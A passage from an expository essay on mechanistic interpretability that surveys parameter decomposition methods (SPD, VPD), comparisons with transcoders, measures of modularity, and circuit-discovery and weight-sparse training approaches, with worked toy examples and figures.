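*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the parts of APD that caused these problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*, which take little memory and can later be grouped into larger components. SPD trains small networks to estimate the *causal importance* of every subcomponent on every input, instead of fixing k. An importance of 0 means we can remove any fraction of the subcomponent without changing the output, and an importance of 1 means all of it has to stay.

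At each training step, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.2 keeps between 20% and 100% of its strength. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance estimates so that the output stays about the same despite these reductions, while a penalty pushes the importances towards zero. A subcomponent can therefore keep a low importance only if the network works about equally well with all, part or none of it.

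On the toy network with five features, SPD recovered the directions to three decimal places and the lengths to within 1%. Bushnaq and colleagues then made the task harder by inserting a layer that only copies the two neurons' values. An activation-based method can keep adding narrower entries for such a layer because five different features pass through it. APD failed on the modified network, while SPD used two of the 20 subcomponents available for the layer, the smallest number that can add up to a matrix of rank two.

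SPD also corrected an earlier result. In the network with 100 functions, APD had divided the last weight matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD produced 50 subcomponents, many of which were active together even when only one feature was present, so the matrix is better described as a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice of the setting k. SPD has a similar setting, the strength of the penalty on importance. When they made the penalty too strong, the matrix again split into roughly one subcomponent per function, but the reconstruction error also rose, so a researcher who didn't know the right answer would have a sign that something was wrong.

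These tests were still far from real language models. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to transformers and recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that copies from earlier in its input. In GPT-2 Small, they found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

### Decomposing a whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* presents adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) and applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD keeps SPD's random cuts and adds adversarial ones. For the adversarial cuts, a search procedure chooses how much of each supposedly unimportant subcomponent to remove, within the permitted range, to change the output as much as possible. Training makes the decomposition withstand both kinds of cut.

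The other main addition is a penalty on subcomponents that the model needs often. Even a rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms, if the model uses them on different inputs and their sum happens to have rank one. The ordinary penalty on importance does not favor separating them. If the model needs the combined part at 1,000 positions in a text, and each mechanism at 500 of them, the total is 1,000 either way. The new penalty multiplies the number of positions where each part is needed, n, by log₂(1 + n). The penalty is then about 9,970 for the combined part and about 8,970 for the two separate parts together, so it favors separating them.

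The appendix to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* justifies the logarithm in terms of description length. An error in a part's weights does harm every time the model uses that part, so frequently used parts need more bits of precision. The researchers admit, though, that they found the formula largely by trial and error.

VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 weight matrices, but only about 10,000 had any effect. The model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. Many subcomponents had recognisable roles, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". Most of the subcomponents in the attention layers spanned several heads.

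With all the subcomponents in place, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. It rose to 2.84 under random cuts and 2.94 when only the subcomponents with non-zero importance remained. The original model had reached these losses after about 27% and 12% of its training, so the subcomponents marked as important leave out much of what the model learned later.

### Comparison with transcoders

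A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to compute a layer's output from its input using a long list of entries, only a few of which are active at a time. It replaces the layer with a different mechanism, whereas VPD's subcomponents are pieces of the layer itself. The VPD researchers replaced the neuron layers of their model with each kind of reconstruction and measured how much the prediction loss increased. For the same number of active parts, the loss increased less with VPD under all three ways they counted the parts.

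This comparison favoured VPD, which trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce one layer at a time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that VPD's lead disappeared when the researchers also trained transcoders on the final output. The best transcoders increased the loss by only 0.18 when each received the original model's activations, as in training, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations that earlier replacements had altered. Accurate copies of the layers would do about equally well in both cases, so the gap suggests that the transcoders had learned to work together on the original activations instead of copying the layers. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42.

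The researchers also tested for feature splitting by running VPD with half to four times the original number of subcomponents. VPD used about the same number each time, whereas transcoders used more entries whenever more were available. In a small transcoder, 57.0% of the entries had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run when matched against the largest.

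The second of these results is weaker evidence against splitting than the steady number of subcomponents in use. Two parts counted as a match only if their write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. When the researchers repeated VPD at one size with different random starting points, the average similarity between a subcomponent's write direction and its closest counterpart was only 0.48. Many subcomponents may therefore have had no match in the other run, let alone two.

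The repeated runs also show that VPD does not find a unique decomposition. Whole subcomponents, which have to match in both the direction they read and the direction they write, had an average similarity of 0.28, well above the 0.01 expected by chance but far from agreement. Transcoders with the usual training agreed more closely, averaging 0.81 for the kind that treats each layer separately. The researchers doubt that a single correct decomposition exists and think there may be a space of equally good ones. These would be rival decompositions, but nobody has yet checked whether they imply different ontologies or only divide the same mechanisms in different places.

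### Editing by hand

Since the subcomponents are pieces of the model's own weights, researchers can change the model by editing one of them. The VPD team picked a subcomponent that matters mainly after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced the direction it writes with the direction that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but it also had some effect on other predictions.

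*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that learns a low-rank change to a weight matrix from examples. With 947 training examples, LoRA disturbed the model's other predictions less than the hand edit did, both near emoticons and in the rest of the data. With ten examples, it disturbed them less near emoticons but not across the whole dataset. The comparison is probably biased toward VPD, because the team chose emoticons after noticing that the model had subcomponents devoted to them.

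The edit is relevant to ontology because it is a causal test. It supports the claim that this subcomponent acts at the start of emoticons and seldom elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of what the subcomponent originally contributed there, because it overwrote the half of the subcomponent that made that contribution.

### The lookup-table decomposition

The description-length formula has a serious loophole, because a lookup table can score well on it. For every input x in the data, we could invent a component θₓ that produces the right output on x, and count it as active on x alone, so that each input needs exactly one component. Suppose there are a million inputs, and each component has a total rank of 24, one for each weight matrix. With α = 8, the description takes 20 + 24 × 8 = 212 bits per input, while VPD's 205 active subcomponents take about 4,400 bits by the same formula. But we can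 construct the table without examining the network's weights, so it can't explain how the network works.

Requiring the components to add up to the weights does not close the loophole. Braun and colleagues describe a similar case with C unrelated expert networks E₁, E₂ and so on, each good at one of the tasks that the original network θ performs. We can define

P_c = E_c + (θ − ΣE) / C,

where ΣE is the sum of all the experts. The components P_c add up exactly to θ, because each takes an equal share of whatever the experts leave over. One component is still enough for each task.

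VPD requires the output to stay the same when we remove *any* combination of the unneeded components, not just all of them. The lookup table fails this requirement. On input x it needs only θₓ, but if we leave in a thousand components made for other inputs, they add their own contributions to the computation and ruin the output. The requirement counts against ordinary feature splitting for the same reason. If ten narrow parts replace one broad part and only one of them should be active, leaving in the other nine makes the signal too strong and points it in the wrong direction.

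The task with shapes and faces shows why removing everything at once is too weak a test. When neither pair matches, the correct output is 1. If we delete both comparison components from the hand-built network, both pairs appear to match and the output is still 1, which would suggest that the network needs neither comparison. Deleting just one changes the output to 0, so both correctly count as necessary under the stricter test.

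A full two-part code would also exclude the lookup table. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* leaves the bits needed to write down the subcomponents out of its formula for grouping them, because those bits are counted only once and become negligible with enough data. For a lookup table they never become negligible, since every new input adds another component. But a limited amount of splitting adds only a fixed number of components, and with enough data the total bits saved across inputs would exceed the bits needed to write those components down. Testing the components in any combination can catch that kind of splitting too.

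The stricter test also lets us combine explanations. If one set of components is enough for one input and another is enough for a second, keeping both sets should work for both inputs. Without this property, a researcher could collect thousands of short explanations, each of a single input, that contradict one another.

A robust account can be much longer than a merely sufficient one. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Six subcomponents are enough to raise this to 0.895. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. This explanation is easy to understand, but an adversarial choice of which other subcomponents to leave in reduces the probability to less than 0.0005. A search for an account that withstands such choices produced one with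 150 subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack. The six subcomponents explain why the model might predict "her", but they leave out whatever keeps it from predicting something else.

### How much robustness to require

VPD itself only partly passes the test. The researchers measured how much adversarial cuts could change the model's predictions, using a divergence that is zero when the predictions are identical.

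| Steps taken by the search | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model still produces partly sensible text. After 320 steps, it gives almost no probability to the words that the original model predicts, although the search has changed only subcomponents that VPD marked as unimportant.

Even a correct decomposition is not expected to be perfectly robust, because in a network with superposition, mechanisms that are not in use still add a little noise to the computation. Suppose that 1,000 idle mechanisms each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some value. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.3. A search that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 5, which could easily change the output. When the researchers measured robustness, they therefore made the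 search use the same cuts for a whole batch of texts, so it could not tailor them to the noise in each one. The divergences in the table come from this restricted search, so such noise is unlikely to explain all of the failure at 320 steps.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does not say how much robustness is enough in general. It suggests checking that the decomposition withstands the cuts people would actually make when they study or edit a model. This standard is reasonable for a tool, but when used to attribute an ontology it has the same weakness as the choice of α, because two researchers with different purposes could accept different decompositions of the same network.

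A more recent method, from *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), drops the requirement and uses activations to choose among the many possible decompositions of a weight matrix. It trains a dictionary of activations alongside the components and switches each component on exactly when its dictionary entry is active. The components have to reproduce only the output of the matrix being studied, which is easier to learn in a deep network than reproducing the model's final output. This allowed Cao and colleagues to decompose a matrix in Qwen-3-8B, which has about 120 times as many parameters as the model in the VPD study.

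Cao and colleagues also compared their method with VPD on a matrix in Gemma 2 2B. They showed a language model four examples on which a component was active and one on which it was not. The language model picked out the odd one 62% of the time for their components and 20% of the time for VPD's, which is no better than guessing. They had tried adding VPD's ablation and sum requirements to their own method, but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. Their components are clearly easier to interpret at this scale. But apart from the limited number of components, little in the training discourages a lookup table, and tying each component to a dictionary entry may bring back the splitting that parameter decomposition was supposed to avoid.

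### Short weights and short computations

Even a robust and unique decomposition of the weights would leave open what kind of description should be short, a question *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises in discussing minimum description length. VPD shortens the description of the weights that the model uses on each input, but researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, the sequence of non-linear steps from input to output. The paper calls the description of the weights a proxy for the description of the computation, and lists a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is as an open problem.

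A layer with a short description can easily compute something more complex than a layer with a long one. In the larger toy network that Bushnaq and colleagues tested, the inserted layer copies ten numbers without changing them. Its matrix has rank ten, so with C = 1024 and α = 8 the description-length formula gives 10 + 80 = 90 bits on every input, even though copying is about the simplest computation there is. A rank-one matrix takes 18 bits, a fifth as many, but it can send one number to 50 neurons that switch on at different thresholds, and the sum of their outputs can follow a curve with 50 bends.

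The graphs from the VPD study have the same limitation. They show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the rule by which several influences combine, so we can't calculate the model's output from the graph alone. For the task with shapes and faces, such a graph might show that both comparisons affect the answer, without showing that the answer is 1 when they agree. We need that rule to attribute M to the network, which implements it in the non-linear neurons where the subcomponents' effects combine. The VPD researchers have begun to measure how subcomponents interact at those neurons. Their first results suggest that the interactions are simpler than they could have been, possibly because parts are hard to remove in any combination if many of them depend on one another.

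## Modularity

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact little and do different jobs. Parts that interact little are easier to remove one at a time, and easier to describe, because we can explain each without saying much about the others. In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon described a related condition that he thought was common in nature and society. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions inside its parts are strong, while those between parts are weak but not negligible.

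Simon's example of near-decomposability is a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate fairly well, while thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the differences within each room disappear in a few hours, but the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run they affect it only through their average temperatures. If there are eight cubicles in three rooms, three temperature readings are soon enough to describe the building as well as eight did, so near-decomposability is a kind of simplicity.

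### Counting links

Network scientists measure something similar with a score that they also call modularity. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, bases it on the number of links that fall within groups minus the number expected by chance. For a division of a network into groups, the score is

Q = Σ [eᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)²],

where m is the number of links, eᵢ is the number inside group i, and dᵢ is the number of link ends attached to the group's nodes. If we cut every link in half and rejoined the ends at random, about (dᵢ/2m)² of the links would have both ends in group i.

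Suppose six nodes form two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, and one more link joins 3 to 4. That makes seven links and 14 link ends.

| Division | Share of links within groups | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6 | 0.714 | 0.592 | 0.122 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 3, 5, 6 | 0.286 | 0.500 | −0.214 |
| All six together | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

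The division into triangles scores highest, as we would hope. If no division of a network scores above zero, Newman's method leaves the network whole, and Newman calls it indivisible.

A high modularity score is weak evidence of real modules. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reports that large random graphs with an average of about one link per node almost always have divisions that score close to 1. In denser random graphs, the best score is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the average number of links per node. Deleting a neural network's weak connections before scoring it could therefore raise the score just by making the graph sparser.

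The highest-scoring division can also be wrong. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) describes a ring of 24 groups, each made of five fully connected nodes, with a single link between neighbouring groups. Treating each group as a module scores 0.8674, but merging neighbours into pairs scores 0.8712. With fewer than 22 groups in the ring, keeping them separate would score higher. Whether two groups count as one module therefore depends on the size of the rest of the network, much as the threshold for merging two parameter components depended on how many other components there were.

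Very different divisions may also score almost equally well. In a network of 20 similar groups, merging two of them lowers the score by at most 0.005. There are at least 524,288 ways to combine the groups, although larger mergers lower the score more. Good and colleagues examined three metabolic networks and found that the high-scoring divisions differed in which nodes made up the largest modules.

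### Wiring, selectivity and damage

Graph modularity depends only on how parts are connected. Researchers also call a part a module if it responds selectively to one kind of task, or if damaging it impairs one function but not others. A part can be a module by one of these three definitions and not by another. Neuroscientists regard *double dissociation*, in which damage to one part impairs function A but not B and damage to another part impairs B but not A, as the best evidence of separate modules.

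Clusters of connected neurons do not necessarily have different functions. According to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), forcing a network's connections into clusters lowered its accuracy and did not make the clusters specialise in meaningful categories. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs did produce groups that responded to categories such as dogs or vehicles, with little loss of accuracy.

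Neighboring neurons can also have different functions. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six language models on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most, then replaced those neurons' activations with values from altered problems that had different answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same type and 2.5% on tasks of other types.

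Formal reasoning dominates the first average because it accounts for 20 of the tasks and about two thirds of the within-type task pairs. For social reasoning, the drops were only 7.9% and 2.0%. The neurons for all four types were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so the modules did not follow the network's built-in divisions. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

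Training can change how modular a network becomes. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, found that sparsity penalties encourage specialised subnetworks, mostly in the deeper layers. Han and colleagues found modules in models whose training objective did not penalise the number of active neurons, so modules can apparently form without such a penalty.

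### Modules made of subspaces

Networks without specialised neurons may still have modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for them in subspaces, which are sets of directions that may each mix many neurons. Their clearest tests use recurrent networks of 256 neurons. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a kind of translation for the activations. It can reorder the neurons, rotate the activation space, or apply a more general reversible linear map, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space.
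2. Divide the new coordinates into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder.
3. Train the translation so that a linear readout of each task's block is enough to give that task's answers.
4. Run the network with one block set to zero at every time step, and measure the accuracy on both tasks.

They applied it to networks that receive a noisy stimulus and output either its motion or its colour, depending on a cue. With the general linear map, removing each block had the following effects.

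| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The double dissociation index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the difference is negative. The intended drops here are 0.364 and 0.314, and the unintended ones are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. The rest of the network matters to both tasks, so there is also shared or redundant machinery outside the two modules.

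Other networks learned 11 tasks at once. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that seem to share no computation: pointing away from a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, and others used tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. In the softplus networks, about 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

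| Parts | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Even a search for better groups of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore has no modules if its parts must be groups of neurons, but fairly clear ones if they can be subspaces. For the motion and colour task, rotations did not help either, and only the general linear map revealed a double dissociation.

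These experiments also show that a variable that can be read from a network's activations may be irrelevant to the network's behaviour. In the motion and colour networks, one direction predicted the strength of the motion well, and another did the same for colour, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

The results for larger models are weaker evidence of modularity. Saha and colleagues found subspaces that separate content from style in image models, and grammar from meaning in language models, but they did not test the models' abilities with those subspaces removed. Instead, they checked which inputs lay close together in each subspace. In one image model, an image's nearest neighbours shared its style 16 times as often in the style subspace as in the content subspace. With groups of neurons in place of subspaces, the ratio was 1.1. This shows selectivity but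 does not establish a double dissociation.

### One part for each class

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask whether we can divide a classifier into one part for each class it recognises. They set two conditions:

- **Fidelity.** The parts, put back together, must disagree with the original network on at most 10% of inputs near a decision boundary. In the experiments, these were the 20% of inputs on which the network's top answer had the smallest lead.
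- **Distinctness.** Each part must leave out at least 30% of the network's units (neurons or channels). For any two parts, the units they share must make up at most half of all the units they use between them.

For each class, they trained a mask that switches off some units while leaving the weights unchanged. The training data included inputs very close to the boundary.

| Network and task | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Conditions met |
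|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 14 categories of text | 5.2% | 36% | Both |
| BERT, 4 categories of news | 21.3% | 40% | Distinctness only |
| ResNet and DeiT, images | Above the limit | Within the limit | Distinctness only |

Both conditions are necessary. On the task with 14 categories, an ordinary pruning method had only 1% disagreement, but its parts overlapped by up to 99%, so some were nearly copies. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely pass their test and vision models do not, but the language result comes from one model, which failed on one of its two tasks.

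The successful case is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each part kept half the units, and the two parts overlapped by 36%, so they are no more distinct than two halves chosen at random, which would overlap by about 33%. Méloux and colleagues found that small networks contain many subnetworks that can each reproduce the behaviour, and such spare capacity might explain this result too. A double dissociation, in which removing either part's units from the full network impairs only that part's class, would be better evidence, but the test does not check for one.

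The failures have a similar limitation because the masks remove whole neurons or channels. Saha and colleagues also found little separation in image models at the level of neurons. A vision model might fail Lee and colleagues' test and still have modules that are subspaces.

### Which circuit is more modular

M looks more modular than M*. In M, the shapes feed only B1 and the faces feed only B2, and each pair affects the output through a single bit. In M*, D2 reads all four inputs. M also has the higher graph score. Its best division puts A1, A2 and B1 in one group and the other nodes in another, with Q = 0.32. The best division of M* matches this one, with D1 in place of B1, but has a Q of only 0.20. Even 0.20 overstates the modularity of M*, because D1 doesn't affect the output. Without D1, every wire in M* is attached to D2, and no division scores above zero.

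Double dissociation can favour either circuit. It requires two functions, so suppose the sealed device gives two reports, and each pair matches half the time, independently of the other pair. Holding a variable fixed then reduces the accuracy of any report that depends on it from 100% to 50%.

| Reports | Index for B1 and B2 | Index for D1 and D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the shapes match; whether the faces match | 0.5 | 0 |
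| Whether the shapes match; whether the two comparisons agree | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, D1 and D2 fail because the report about the faces is XNOR(D1, D2), so fixing D1 spoils both reports. In the second row, B1 causes the same problem because both reports depend on it. The test therefore depends on a list of functions that the researcher supplies, and someone who starts with "faces" will find M.

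Han and colleagues offer a partial answer to this problem. When they grouped their tasks only by which neurons the tasks shared, the groups closely matched the four types. Evidence from inside a network can therefore support a list of functions, although here the researchers had chosen the tasks to represent those types.

### Changing the basis

The main objection to modularity as a criterion is that it seems to be a property of the description rather than the system, because a change of basis can create or destroy modules. Translating B1 and B2 into D1 and D2 loses no information, but it removes the variable that was about the faces alone. Rotating a network's activations can also spread two separate functions over every neuron.

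Saha and colleagues reply that linear maps cannot produce modules arbitrarily. In the motion and colour networks, the trained maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts averaged 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01. Shuffled answers contain no pattern for a map to fit, so a better control is a pair of real tasks that share most of their computation. For one such pair, comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, the best index was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks.

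This reply covers only linear maps. Given the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, we can't expect it to hold for unrestricted maps. The search for modules in subspaces therefore relies on the same preference for simple translations as the use of linear alignment maps. That preference rules out translating B1 and B2 into D1 and D2, because the translation is not linear.

A system may also not be modular. A good test should be able to show this, and Newman's score, the double dissociation index and the two conditions of Lee and colleagues all can. If a system has no modules, modularity gives no reason to choose one ontology over another, and choosing the most modular account anyway would impose divisions that the system lacks. Simon saw a related danger that complex systems without near-decomposable structure might largely escape our observation and understanding. He left open how far the world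 is hierarchical and how far it only appears so because we miss the rest.

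## Simple causal graphs

Modularity concerns how the arrows in a causal graph are arranged. A simpler and very common criterion is to prefer graphs with few nodes (variables) and few arrows, because they leave less to explain.

### Counting arrows

M has six arrows: four from the inputs to B1 and B2, and two from B1 and B2 to C. M* has seven: two into D1, four into D2, and one that copies D2 to C. Without the copy step, M* would have the same number of arrows as M. If we treat D2 itself as the output, M* has six arrows and one node fewer than M.

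D1 does not affect the output of M*, so someone who only wants to keep the behaviour can delete D1 and its two arrows.

| What we leave out of M* | Arrows in M | Arrows in M* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 7 |
| The copy | 6 | 6 |
| D1 | 6 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 4 |

The graph with four arrows connects each of the four inputs directly to the output. Every function of four inputs fits that graph, so if we count only arrows, we will always prefer the account that reveals least about the system's inner workings.

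We can avoid this by allowing each rule at most two inputs. The function then needs at least three rules and six arrows, and M has exactly that many. But so do 14 other graphs, because XNOR gives the same result in whatever order we combine the inputs. One of the 14 compares the first shape with the first face, then the second shape with the second face, and then the two results.

### Pruning a network

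For a trained network, researchers usually start from a graph of its built-in parts, such as attention heads and layers of neurons. Circuit discovery is the search for the smallest piece of this graph that keeps some behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. In one of their tests, GPT-2 Small reads sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and continues with a number above 17. A second set of sentences, which give no reason to prefer one ending over another, supplies replacement values. The algorithm works as follows:

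1. Start with the whole graph and work back from the output towards the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming connection and replace the value it carries with its value on a sentence from the second set.
3. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from those of the full model.
4. If the change is below a threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. This agreement shows that the automation works, but it is weaker evidence that the circuit is the network's real mechanism, because the earlier researchers had used the same kind of replacement experiment. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) introduced a method that tests connections together by gradient descent instead of one at a time. In a 13-billion-parameter model, it found circuits that matched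 the model's performance with 0.04% of the connections.

A higher threshold produces smaller circuits that deviate further from the full model, as Bayat Makou and colleagues explain. ACDC applies the threshold to each deletion separately, so small losses can accumulate. With a threshold of 0.001, for example, 10,000 deletions could add up to a change of almost 10.

The replacement values also matter. Researchers may use zeros, a part's average activation or its activation on another input. Conmy and colleagues prefer activations from another input, since zeros and averages can put a network into states it would never normally reach. However, on two tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms, ACDC did badly with values from other inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

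Swapping in activations from other inputs can also hide parts that the model needs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give the example of a model that must remember whether a variable in a computer program holds a set or a string. If both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, swapping activations between them does not disturb the parts that copy the name. The search then discards those parts, although the model cannot do the task without them.

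### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Even with a fixed threshold and fixed replacement values, "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, using a toy network with two binary inputs, x1 and x2. The network has six parts:

- v1 outputs x2.
- v2 and v3 both output x1.
- v4 and v5 both output XOR(x1, x2), which is 1 when the inputs differ.
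- v6 always outputs 0.

The network combines all six with XOR. Identical parts cancel, so its output is always x2.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides giving the right output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a part whose deletion breaks the circuit | v1 to v5 |
| Locally minimal | Deleting any single part breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Deleting any part or group of parts breaks it | v2, v4 |
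| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v1 |

Hadad and colleagues show that a single pass through the parts, like ACDC's, guarantees only the weakest kind. Repeating the pass until no single deletion is possible guarantees the second.

The last two circuits in the table suggest different ontologies, because one reads x2 directly while the other computes it from x1 and whether the inputs differ. The smallest circuit, v1, also describes the whole network poorly. It omits v2, which reverses the answer when flipped in the full network, and v3, which normally cancels v2.

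Hadad and colleagues also reduce the dependence on particular replacement values, using software that proves properties of neural networks. The software certifies that a circuit keeps working for every value the removed parts could take as the input varies over a continuous range. So far they have done this for vision models that are standard in network verification research, which are much smaller than current language models.

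### Backup parts

Suppose a device has two parts that each register whether the faces match, and either one is enough to produce the right answer. A pruning loop deletes whichever part it tests first, because the device still answers correctly with the other. It then has to keep the second part, so the final graph contains only one of the two, and the order of testing determines which. Conmy and colleagues report a case in which the order affected their results.

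*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods recover parts that must work together and parts whose effects add up, but miss some of the parts when any one of them is enough. It recommends both corrupting one part of a normal run, which reveals parts that must work together, and restoring one part of a corrupted run, which reveals parts that are sufficient alone.

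A graph without the backup part wrongly predicts that damage to the remaining part will destroy the ability. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites research on a "hydra effect", in which language models repair themselves after losing a part.

One remedy is to test the rest of the network too. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which several circuits scored perfectly when the tests changed only the circuit or only preserved it. Two further tests, which measured whether the rest of the network could restore or disrupt the behaviour, singled out one set of nodes. However, versions of that circuit that connected the same nodes differently all scored the same. We could still choose the version with the fewest connections, but no causal evidence would support the choice.

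### Transformers trained with few weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to have a small graph, instead of searching for one in a finished network. The networks learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do it with every other node fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models, with almost no zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

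One circuit closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron detects the opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake.

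Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models containing these small circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

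Sparse training did not remove all redundancy. In the bracket circuit, a later layer repeated and amplified the signal for nesting depth. The researchers deleted this later signal by hand and strengthened the earlier one to compensate. As a check, they replaced the later signal with a linear function of the earlier one. This raised the model's overall prediction loss by 0.0007, while deleting the later signal outright raised it by 0.004. The later signal was therefore mostly redundant, but the published graph is still somewhat simpler than the network.

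*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

A small circuit in a sparse model shows how the sparse model does the task. A dense model might do it differently, because nothing in its training discouraged extra connections. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the two kinds of model work similarly. Both have trouble predicting the same words, and dense models of similar capability also fail on long nested lists. The second finding is more informative because Gao and colleagues predicted it from the sparse circuit, and Geiger and colleagues look for this kind of success on new inputs. However, mechanisms other than averaging could also fail on long lists.

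For a more direct test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every layer. Training required good predictions even when a run started in one model and finished in the other. They then edited the sparse model's activations to represent a single quotation mark instead of a double one, and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

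These results suggest that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark. They do not show that it shares the rest of the sparse graph, since one connection in the sparse model could correspond to many overlapping paths in the dense one. Training covered only runs with a single switch between models, though ideally it would have covered every mixture of sparse and dense layers. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. For now, weight-sparse training mainly builds a different system that is easier to understand. Attributing that system's ontology to an ordinary model requires an alignment map, and unrestricted alignment maps can match any algorithm to any network that performs the task.

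### The algorithmic Markov condition

A preference for small graphs may only reflect what people find easy to understand. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) offers a reason to expect the true graph to be simple in a particular sense. It starts from the problem that observations often can't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. We can write any joint distribution as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), and both graphs have one arrow.

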